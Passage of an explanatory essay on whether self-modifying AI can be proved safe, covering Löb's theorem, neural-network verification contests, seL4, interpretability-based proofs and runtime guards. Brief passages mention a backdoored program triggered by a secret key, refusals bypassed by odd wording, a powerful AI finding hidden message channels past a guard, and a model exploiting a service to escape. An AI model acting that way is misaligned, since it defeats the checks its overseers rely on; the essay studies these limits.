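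*Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which makes trust easier to handle. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Goertzel had proposed a design with fixed parts in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). His AI can replace the programs that search for plans, predict results and control its behaviour, but a fixed program selects the replacements, and a separate evaluator scores possible futures against the original goal. Goertzel conjectured that the AI would provably keep its goal if the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He did not finish his proof, and he expected the evaluator to be the hardest part because it would have to preserve the spirit of the goal as the world changed.

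This kind of design avoids the obstacle because the AI only has to prove that its successor still has certain components, not that the successor reasons correctly. Similarly, a program that checks other programs for errors can check its own code. It can report that its code never adds a number to a piece of text, and it does not have to prove that all its reports are true to do so. However, the AI cannot improve the fixed components, so any mistake in them remains unless people correct it.

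Yudkowsky thought that two other problems went deeper than the Löbian obstacle, and the 2013 paper solved neither. One is that an AI in the real world has to act on probabilities. New information can overturn a judgement of probability but not a valid proof. A purely logical AI can therefore have one component suggest plans and another check them, even if the first is unreliable. This arrangement fails when the AI reasons with probabilities. Suppose the first component suggests a bridge design and mentions only true facts in its favour, such as the strength of the steel, while leaving out the soft riverbed. The checker may then conclude that the bridge is probably safe when it isn't.

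The other problem is that a real AI has limited computing power, so it cannot find the best possible action. If it accepts any action that is good enough, a successor built to the same standard could achieve far less than was possible.

### Trust without certainty

Probabilities cause these problems, but they also offer a way round Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). One reason is that Löb's theorem depends on being able to combine proofs. If F proves S, and also proves that S implies T, then it proves T. Near-certainty does not combine in the same way, because an AI that is 99 per cent sure of S, and 99 per cent sure that S implies T, may be only 98 per cent sure of T. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) includes the ability to combine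 proofs among the conditions from which the theorem follows. It also shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences about themselves, and proposes two that don't.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2013 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues as a partial way round the obstacle. They showed that a system can give a probability to every statement in its language, including statements about its own probabilities. It can represent these probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly. For example, if it gives a statement a probability between 0.70 and 0.72, it can give probability 1 to the claim that its probability for that statement lies between those limits. They proved that such a system exists mathematically, but no computer can calculate all its probabilities.

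A computer can in principle carry out logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016. It sets each statement's probability like a price in a market where simple programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true. Over time, it comes to treat its later estimates as reliable.

Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates one of these results, which is that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that doesn't. One assumption is that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is true of no real agent. For example, a logically omniscient person who learned the rules of chess would immediately know how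 to play perfectly.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces this assumption with logical induction. An agent with imperfect estimates may see an advantage in modifying itself, but the size of this apparent advantage depends on how large its errors are. As the agent learns, the advantage it sees falls towards zero on average. The result still needs other assumptions, for instance that some of the agent's choices are independent of others, or that it keeps exploring its environment.

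An average error that falls towards zero is a much weaker guarantee than a proof by induction. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake at its 10th rewrite, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on. Its average error falls towards zero, but it never stops making mistakes, and any one of them could be fatal. An AI that learns by trying things may also do something that nobody can undo.

The result is about an agent that has no reason to change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the tiling problem, in which an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy.

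Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to DupocBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays a copy of itself, it follows from the code that a short enough proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. The theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists if the maximum length is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem helps here because DupocBot makes the statement true by proving it, whereas Parent can't make an action safe by proving that it is safe.

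*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces the requirement of a complete proof with one of approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This may be enough for a system that people can inspect and correct at the end of each period, but it doesn't provide the guarantee over a billion rewrites that Yudkowsky wanted.

### An impossibility or an unsolved problem

Löb's theorem rules out a design in which an AI that acts on proofs in F uses F alone to approve, on general grounds, a successor that also acts on proofs in F. It leaves open designs with fixed components, a supply of stronger systems, or trust short of certainty. The infinite sequences from 2013 show that even an AI that requires proof can sometimes approve an unlimited series of successors. For an AI that rebuilds its own reasoning, deals with uncertainty and has limited computing power, the obstacle is part of an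 unsolved design problem that nobody has proved unsolvable.

Yudkowsky treated it as a problem of this kind from the start. He admitted that the paper described something very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is a long way from a working chess computer, but someone who could not provide the description would be confused about chess. A commenter on his post doubted that the work would ever be relevant, because researchers could model a future AI in so many other ways. Yudkowsky replied that a simple formal model at least lets people state exactly what they cannot yet do.

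The commenter's doubt looks reasonable given how self-improving systems have developed. Agents in Zhang and colleagues' archive never have to prove that their successors reason correctly, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them from changing themselves. But the induction argument cannot establish that later versions are safe, because nobody has proved the first agent safe and new agents enter the archive without a proof.

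## How much proof real systems allow, and at what cost

A designer who has an exact safety property to prove may still lack the resources to prove it. Neural networks, which today's leading AI systems use, are the hardest cases because nobody wrote them line by line.

### Worst-case results for neural networks

A common kind of neural network consists of units called ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive or 0 if it isn't. If we fix in advance which units are on, meaning that their total is positive, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But *n* units can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

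*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes Reluplex, an algorithm that avoids most of these combinations. It first solves the linear part, ignoring the on-off choices, and tries both cases for a unit only when it has to. Its inventors used it on 45 networks of 300 units each from ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They also found that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would lead to quick methods for all the others.

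The "solution" here is an input that makes the network break the rule. Such an input might have so many digits that it would be slow to check. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closed this gap in the original proof by using a list of which units are on, which is always short and from which a computer can quickly work out a bad input.

The problem is hard because networks can compute logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can compute "*a* or *b* or *c*" as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*), one of the building blocks in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). We can turn any logic puzzle into a network that gives a forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution, using enough of these units and a few more to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the network is safe then means proving that the puzzle has no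 solution.

One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every input. Most computer scientists believe that in any proof system, some safe networks have only extremely long proofs of safety. This is a precise version of the claim that a proof exists but is too long to be practical. If they are right, faster searching would not help with those networks, because there would be no short proof to find.

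Simpler networks have the same worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking is hard for networks with two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks with only four units per layer. Such a narrow network can carry out any computation if its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. Comparing a network with its replacement is no easier, since *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves that finding an input on which two networks disagree is also NP-complete.

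However, a worst-case result does not make any particular network hard to check. The organisers of an annual verification contest included 100 networks made from random logic puzzles, in much the way just described. The largest puzzles had 100 variables, giving 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools settled every network, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Unlike the contestants, who had to check the networks as given, a designer can also add a runtime guard.

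### Does checking get harder as AI gets stronger?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that proofs of safety become infeasible as AI improves. A more capable system can do more damage, so society will require a lower chance of failure. It can also behave in more ways, and the time needed to check them all grows exponentially. Yao proves that checking whether a system is safe on every input is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is always true.

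Programmers often ignore worst cases, because many methods that could be slow in theory are fast in practice. Yao replies that this is too risky for a powerful AI with the wrong goals, which would seek out the unusual situations where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a guarantee covering every input a given AI might face. But the theorem is about the AI that is hardest for the checker, and designers can choose which AI to submit for checking, even though they can't choose the inputs it will meet in the world.

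They lose this advantage when they did not write the program themselves. Yao describes a program that misbehaves only when it receives a secret key, which is hidden so well that finding it would require breaking a code. No checker could be expected to discover the misbehavior, but a checker that requires a proof of safety would reject the program, because no correct proof exists.

Yao also claims that tolerating a few errors does not help. The theorem behind this claim covers only tolerances below the smallest error rate an imperfect system could have, which is one input in 2¹⁰⁰ for a system with 100-bit inputs. By Yao's formula, the range of tolerances for which checking is hard shrinks as systems become more complex, so it eventually excludes the one-in-a-billion failure rate that Yao expects society to demand.

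Random testing can establish a rate like that. If a system failed on one input in a billion, three billion random tests would reveal a failure about 95 per cent of the time. At 1,000 decisions per second, the speed in Yao's example, the tests would take about 35 days. The test inputs would have to resemble those in real use, and somebody would have to recognise a failure. An opponent might also find a rare bad input that the tests had missed, and that is still a good reason to want a proof.

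Another of Yao's theorems states that the safe settings of a network's learned numbers have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost never find one. This can't be true in general. Suppose a network's output stays between 0 and 1 for every permitted input, and a valve opens only if the output exceeds 10. Changing all the learned numbers very slightly would leave the output far below 10, so the safe settings around this one have nonzero volume. Yao's own experiment also found safe systems among 50,000 simple ones chosen at random, of which 0.372 per cent met the safety threshold.

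Gumbau Mezquita argues for a higher barrier, the complexity class PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the hardest of them are probably harder than NP-complete problems. He assumes without proof that any adequate specification for a self-improving AI needs a very expressive logic. His conclusion about the worst case doesn't depend on that assumption, because even the question of whether an arbitrary program with a fixed amount of memory will ever open valve 7 is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

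The running time of such checks may explode, but he is wrong that their memory use must. He concludes that no verifier can always be right, always give an answer and always be fast, all at once. Engineers usually accept a verifier that sometimes gives no answer, and according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers for large networks usually work this way.

### Programs written to be proved

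seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code. It took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two.

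The seL4 proof rules out crashes and whole classes of security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but not the need to trust the hardware. In 2018, researchers revealed that many modern processors can leak secrets through the timing of their operations, a kind of leak the seL4 proofs did not cover.

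Klein's team kept the kernel small and avoided features of C that are hard to reason about. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* quotes his view that verification benefits from "everything that makes it easier for humans to think about a system". The essay also recommends more research on designing complex systems that people can easily verify.

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that their C compiler, CompCert, never changes what a program does while translating it. By 2009 their work amounted to 42,000 lines, about three quarters of it proof, and had taken about three person-years. Researchers in Utah later tested compilers with millions of random programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found a few in CompCert too, but only in parts the proof did not cover, and six processor-years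 of testing turned up no mistranslation in the rest.

These projects show that premise 3 is false for software of moderate size, but in 2009 such proofs took a lot of work. Linux has more than 30 million lines of code. At seL4's rate, proving it correct would have taken about 70,000 person-years, even if someone had already written down what all of it was supposed to do.

### What people can prove about trained networks

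The annual contest is a good guide to what verifiers can do with neural networks. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that the network will give a photograph the same label if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 of the full range. The verifier must either prove this for all the altered photographs or find one that gets a different label.

The field is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, while 13 tools took part in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The contest still includes questions about the ACAS Xu networks. The original checks on those networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026,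 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 138 million learned numbers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole picture, but each covered only small changes to one photograph, not every photograph the network might receive.

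Some of the other properties did cover every situation within a wide range. In one set, verifiers had to prove that a control system would keep a machine within its safety limits from every permitted starting state. The networks in that set had only 1,000 to 4,000 learned numbers. The network in another set, about the stability of a small drone, had 275 learned numbers.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The contest's image-recognition transformers had only two or three layers and about 70,000 learned numbers, roughly a two-thousandth as many as VGGNet16. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but that result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples. They warned that the remaining properties might not expose a faulty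 verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

A "proof" in this contest is usually a verifier's report that its calculation succeeded. The organisers can catch a false report if another tool finds a counterexample, but they don't yet require proofs that a separate program can check, as Klein's team had for seL4. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round numbers. Relying on one of these results therefore takes more trust than relying on a proof about seL4.

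Training can make a network easier to verify, but often makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, both trained with verification in mind. One classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that small changes would not affect its answer for 66 per cent. The other had wider layers and classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3 per cent and ran out of time on more than twice as many photographs. Networks trained only for accuracy can classify more than 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly.

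Large language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that someone who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs would have to try every input, because the model might fail on any input left out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of length 20. The paper concludes that verifiers need sets of inputs with some structure they can exploit.

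A verifier that can read the model's learned numbers can prove more. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how much the attention inside GPT-2, a language model with 124 million learned numbers, can shift when the input changes slightly. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much a transformer uses each part of its input. The proofs cover attention in single layers, for a few sample inputs. They are far from a proof about what the model will write, and GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards.

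### How understanding a network shortens the proof

A proof about a network should be shorter if the prover knows how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this effect. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and proves that the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

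The researchers then worked out the method the networks had learned. A network attends more to larger numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. It then copies whatever it is attending to, which is usually the largest number.

This knowledge allowed much shorter proofs. The researchers proved that if a network is right about certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be right about the more varied inputs that combine them. Checking only the simple inputs took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking everything. But this method had to assume the worst about some details, so it could guarantee only 95.3 per cent accuracy. A proof that used more of the method the networks had learned took 16 times fewer operations again, but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. The guaranteed figure fell even though the networks'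 actual accuracy had not changed.

The guarantees weakened because the explanation was slightly incomplete. Besides the main pattern, the networks' learned numbers contained small irregularities that looked like noise. In practice these mostly cancelled out and did little harm, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can show why they cancel.

A shop that rounds 1,000 prices to the nearest pound has the same problem. Its total will typically be wrong by only about £9, because the errors from rounding up and rounding down mostly cancel. But someone who doesn't know the prices can guarantee only that the error is no more than £500. In a network, the worst-case errors also grow as they pass from one part to the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the attention calculation separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real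 one, which made the guarantee worthless.

They suspected that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, that is a serious obstacle for larger models, which have many more layers where errors can build up. Their experiment used one-layer networks and a task that can be defined exactly, and they proved average accuracy, not that a network never makes a certain mistake.

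*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to judge claims about how a network works. A good explanation should give a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both. This test is useful because an explanation can sound convincing but account for little of what a network does.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the time formal proof takes. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the next day the proof was in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Putting a research-level proof into such a language used to take specialists months or years.

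Proofs about software now take less human work too. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.7 the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) without human help. It also proved 217 lemmas about parts of the standard library of Rust, a programming language. People had already chosen and proved these lemmas, so the agent did not have to decide what was worth proving, and it may have seen some of the proofs in training. But it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet transferred to the Lean version of Iris.

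*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, a system that uses an existing AI model without further training. On one test, it settled 597 of 600 statements of the kind engineers must prove to show that a program is correct. On another, it proved or refuted all 189 statements. Its makers needed a harder test, so they built one from programming-contest problems, with 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications.

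*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that AI agents can also improve software and prove that their changes are correct. The agent that sped up a storage program by no longer storing the data could not have proved that the new program always returns what users put in.

*Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write and prove whole collections of connected programs. It found that agents are good enough at individual proofs but still struggle to organise a large project. Its 43 test projects leave out most software in which several processes run at once, which is often the hardest kind to get right. People also had to review every specification by hand.

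AI can also build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University entered the 2026 contest with Vibecheck, a neural network verifier they had built with Claude Code in two months. It came second, close behind α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

### Why cheaper proofs may not be enough

For ordinary software, the main obstacle to proof was the effort it took. Klein's team knew why their kernel worked, and most of the 20 person-years went into spelling out the reasons in enough detail for a machine to check. AI can now do much of that work. The 70,000 person-year figure for Linux is therefore a poor guide to how much human effort a proof would take today, though people would still have to decide what to prove.

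It is often unclear whether a large trained network has the property someone wants to prove. In one set of contest questions, verification tools had to prove that rewording a sentence in certain ways would not change how a small network classified it. The sentences were messages sent to chatbots, including medical questions. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, and in 662 cases the property was false. In a set about recognising traffic signs, they found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties and proved none. Language models have similar weaknesses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may agree to it when it is worded oddly, and nobody can prove that such a model always refuses.

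One response is to prove a weaker statement. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a rigorous limit on the probability that a model produces something unsafe. Such a limit could hold even for a model that occasionally fails. But a low probability over ordinary requests would give little protection against someone who searches for the rare request that produces unsafe output.

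Proving a true property requires an argument that covers every input at once, and the difficulty depends more on a network's structure than on its size. Some of the contest's networks had up to 67 million learned numbers, many of them zero, but only two inputs and a regular design that makes verification easier. Five tools settled every question about them. Most of the same tools had far more trouble with the transformers, which had 70,000 learned numbers. The experiments with the largest of four numbers also suggest that structure matters, because knowing how the network worked cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of four million.

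AI may help find this structure, as it helps find proofs. It might explain how part of a network works, or replace that part with an ordinary program that does the same job and is easier to prove correct. But if Gross and colleagues are right that some of what a network does has no short explanation, a better prover will not find one. Designers would then have to train networks differently or accept that they can prove little about the network itself.

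People can still prove a lot about the software around an AI model. The service that OpenAI's model exploited in the Hugging Face break-in was ordinary software, of the kind that AI can now help people verify. Proving that such a service has no flaw of that sort does not require understanding the model that might exploit it to get out.

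## What a precise impossibility theorem would have to say

The sceptics conclude that nobody can prove any powerful self-modifying AI friendly. A theorem that supports this has to cover every powerful AI, and the theorems of Rice and Gödel do not. To show the gap in symbols, let Safe(*p*) mean that the program *p* has some fixed safety property, such as never opening valve 7, and let Cap(*p*) ≥ *c* mean that *p* reaches level *c* on some scale of capability. F ⊢ S means that the formal system F proves S, and F ⊬ S means that it does not.

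- Statement A: ¬∃D ∀*p* (D(*p*) = yes ↔ Safe(*p*)), where D stands for an algorithm that always answers. In words, no algorithm can correctly report, for every program, whether the program is safe.
- Statement B: ∃*p* (Safe(*p*) ∧ F ⊬ Safe(*p*)). In words, some safe program has no proof of safety in F.
- Statement C: ∀*p* (Cap(*p*) ≥ *c* → F ⊬ Safe(*p*)). In words, no program that reaches capability level *c* has a proof of safety in F.

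Rice's theorem implies A, and programs like Searcher prove B for every sound F with enough arithmetic. The sceptics need C, but neither A nor B implies it, because both would still be true if every program that anyone wanted to run had a short proof of safety.

Restricting A and B to powerful programs does not turn either into C, even if those are the only programs that matter. Suppose a programmer takes a safe program that reaches level *c* and attaches Searcher to run in the background. The combination is just as powerful, and it is safe if F is consistent, but F cannot prove that it is safe. Deleting Searcher leaves an equally powerful program that may well have a safety proof in F.

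C can also be true for reasons unrelated to proof. If no program reaches level *c*, or if every program that reaches it is unsafe, then a sound F will never prove such a program safe. A theorem about the limits of proof therefore needs a second result, that at least one safe program reaches level *c*. If C is false, a program that reaches level *c* and a proof of its safety exist, but people might never find them.

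In a 2006 message that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky said an impossibility proof would have to show one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot copy or rewrite itself with "knowable stability" and a small total chance of failure over many rewrites. The second is that nobody can reliably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers chose, as the AI's own changing model of the world represents them. Both are stronger than statement C, because they rule out every way of knowing that the chance of failure is small, not just proofs in F.

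### Rules that a guard can enforce

Runtime guards make C false for a large class of safety properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies guards that watch each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break a rule. One example is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The guard only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the guard stops the program if it tries to send a message. As with the guard on valve 7, F can prove that the guarded program obeys the rule, and a program that already obeys the rule behaves as before.

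So if some program reaches level *c* and obeys the rule, its guarded version provably obeys the rule and, as long as a slight delay doesn't matter, also reaches level *c*, which makes C false. For a rule of this kind, C can be true only if no program can reach level *c* without breaking the rule. For example, if the rule forbids sending messages after reading a file, no program can obey it and still read people's files and then email them summaries. The designer has to give up either the rule or the capability, and better methods of proof would not change that.

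This argument applies to programs of any intelligence, but Schneider states that it assumes the guard can stop the program and see every relevant step, and that the program cannot alter the guard. He warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden. A powerful AI would be good at finding the ones the designers missed.

### What a guard cannot check

Schneider proved that guards of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. Once a customer has paid, a guard can prevent a seller's program from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program might stop. It also cannot guarantee a deadline such as "nobody waits more than 60 seconds", even though that is a safety property, because time keeps passing after the program stops. A guard that can also act can enforce more, for instance by holding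 the customer's payment until the goods arrive.

Secrets are difficult for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, but the guard sees only what the program actually does. The guard can enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the program has read the secret, but that may remove a capability that a safe program could have had. A proof does not have this limitation, because the prover can read the program's text and reason about all its possible runs, so the failure of guards does not establish C.

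But C is true for some safety properties that no guard can check. Suppose an AI inspects software and reports programs that will never stop. Call the AI capable if it eventually reports every program that F can prove will never stop, and accurate if it never reports a program that does stop. Accuracy is a safety property, since nothing the AI does later can undo a false report. A guard cannot enforce it, because in general nobody can tell at the time whether a report is false. Now consider a program called R with these instructions:

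1. Run the AI.
2. If the AI ever reports R, stop. Otherwise, keep going for ever.

Suppose F could prove that the AI is accurate. F can also prove, from R's text, that if the AI reported R, then R would stop and the report would be false. So F could prove that the AI never reports R, and therefore that R never stops. But a capable AI reports every program that F can prove will never stop, so it would report R, and R would stop. F could prove this by tracing R's finite run, so it would prove both that R stops and that it doesn't. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove that any capable AI of this kind is accurate.

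This is a real instance of C. It covers every program with the capability, however it is written, so rewriting the program does not help, although it did with Searcher. If F is sound, a program that searches through F's proofs and reports what it finds is both capable and accurate, so the theorem is not true merely because every capable program is inaccurate.

The sceptics would still need to prove much more. Anyone who accepts that F is sound can add that as an axiom and prove the searching program accurate in the resulting stronger system. Designers could also settle for an AI that reports less than F can prove. For example, an AI that reports only what PA proves will miss some programs that never stop, but ZFC can prove that all its reports are correct. An AI could also be friendly without always being able to tell which programs stop.

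### A liveness property that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove

C can be true for liveness properties too. The best-known example comes from Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers always end at zero. To start a sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that no number above 2 appears. For example, 266 is 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result using powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

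The sequence starting from 3 is short. The number 3 is 2 + 1. Replacing the 2 with a 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. Replacing this 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. The number is now smaller than the base, 4, so there is nothing to replace, and it falls by 1 each time. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence that starts at 4 continues 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for an extremely long time before it falls. *Goodstein’s function* (Caicedo, 2007) gives the position of its first zero as 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 2, a number with about 121 million digits. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that the universe contains fewer than 10⁹⁰ elementary particles.

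The sequence still has to end, because a countdown is hidden inside it:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | 2, 1, 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2 × 7² + 7 + 4 | 2, 1, 4 |

When the coefficient on the right reaches 0, the one to its left falls by 1, and the one on the right starts again from a higher number. That number is always finite, so the coefficient will reach 0 again. Eventually all three reach 0. For larger starting numbers the exponents change too, and the countdown has to run through infinite numbers called ordinals. ZFC can prove that every such countdown ends. PA can prove it for any one starting number, but not for all of them at once.

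The Goodstein function, G, takes a starting number and gives the position of the first zero in its Goodstein sequence, so G(3) is 6. A program for G is only a few lines long, because it only has to generate the sequence and count the terms. PA cannot prove that this program halts on every input, because that would prove Goodstein's theorem. Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove the theorem in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*. Cichon (1983) gave a shorter proof of their result, based on how fast functions grow, in *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results*.

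Caicedo also compares growth rates, using a series of functions that starts with f₀(*n*) = *n* + 1. Each new function applies the previous one *n* times, starting from *n*, so f₁(*n*) is 2*n* and f₂(*n*) is *n* × 2ⁿ. Finding f₃(3) means applying f₂ three times, starting from 3. The results are 3 × 2³ = 24, then 24 × 2²⁴ = 402,653,184, and then 3 × 2^402,653,211. Subtracting 2 from the last result gives G(4).

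The series continues beyond f₁, f₂, f₃ to functions numbered by ordinals. Stanley Wainer proved that if PA can prove that a program always answers, then some function in a certain stretch of this series eventually outgrows the program's answers. But G eventually outgrows every function in that stretch. So for every program that computes G, PA cannot prove that the program always answers. This is statement C, with PA as F, computing G as the capability, and always answering as the property.

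PA can easily prove that the same few lines of code never open valve 7. The capability blocks a proof of one property but doesn't affect a proof of the other, so it makes little sense to call a program "too powerful for proofs" without naming the property.

The one-hour limit would make this program always answer, as it does for a self-modifying AI, but the limited program would no longer compute G. The answer for a starting number of 5 has more than G(4) digits, so no computer could print it.

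A time limit need not remove any capability that people could use. Suppose a program always finishes within 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the length of its input. Designers can add a counter that stops it after 2ⁿ steps and gives a default reply. The counter never changes the program's output, because the program has always finished by then, and PA can prove that the new version always answers. The same method works with any limit that PA can prove to be computable, including limits far longer than the lifetime of the universe. So PA fails only for capabilities that need more time than any such limit allows. Friendliness requires more than answering, though, since a default reply would not help someone who needs a cure for a disease.

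### Two meanings of "arbitrarily powerful"

The sceptics' argument is often about an "arbitrarily powerful" AI, and that phrase can mean two things. For every ladder there may be a wall too high for it, without there being a wall too high for every ladder. Similarly, "for every F, some capability defeats it" is a different claim from "some capability defeats every F". In symbols, with Safe standing for whatever property people want to prove, the two claims are

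∀F ∃*c* ∀*p* (Cap(*p*) ≥ *c* → F ⊬ Safe(*p*))

∃*c* ∀F ∀*p* (Cap(*p*) ≥ *c* → F ⊬ Safe(*p*)).

For some properties, every F has a capability that defeats it. The AI that inspects software is an example, because for any consistent F with enough arithmetic, that capability can be reporting every program that F can prove will never stop. Stronger systems also have examples like Goodstein's. Wilken's *Generalizing Goodstein's theorem and Cichon's independence proof* (2025) constructs sequences that always end, although Π¹₁-CA₀, a system much stronger than PA, cannot prove that they do. Wilken writes that the method extends to even stronger systems.

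The claim that no sound F can prove the property for any program with a given capability is false if at least one such program has the property. If a program is safe, then "this program is safe" is a true statement, and adding it to a sound F as an axiom gives another sound system, which proves the program safe in one line. This proof shouldn't reassure anyone, since it assumes what it was supposed to establish. But because it exists, the claim has to cover only the sound systems that people have good reason to trust.

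With that restriction, the claim becomes harder to dismiss and also harder to state. PA can't prove G, but ZFC can, and people already use ZFC. Shane Legg's powerful predictors are a better example for the sceptics. F cannot prove the power of any predictor above a certain level, and nobody has a reason to believe the particular axiom that would allow the proof. A theorem that showed the same for friendly AI would be a serious result, but it would need a definition of "good reason to trust", which mathematics does not supply.

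Even if a self-improving AI eventually passes every level, that does not make its safety unprovable in every F. An AI that improves forever starts as one program, whose text determines how it will respond to any outside input. If all its later versions are safe whatever input they receive, that is a single true statement about the original program, and some sound system proves it. The difficulty is again whether people would have a reason to trust that system.

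### What the published results prove

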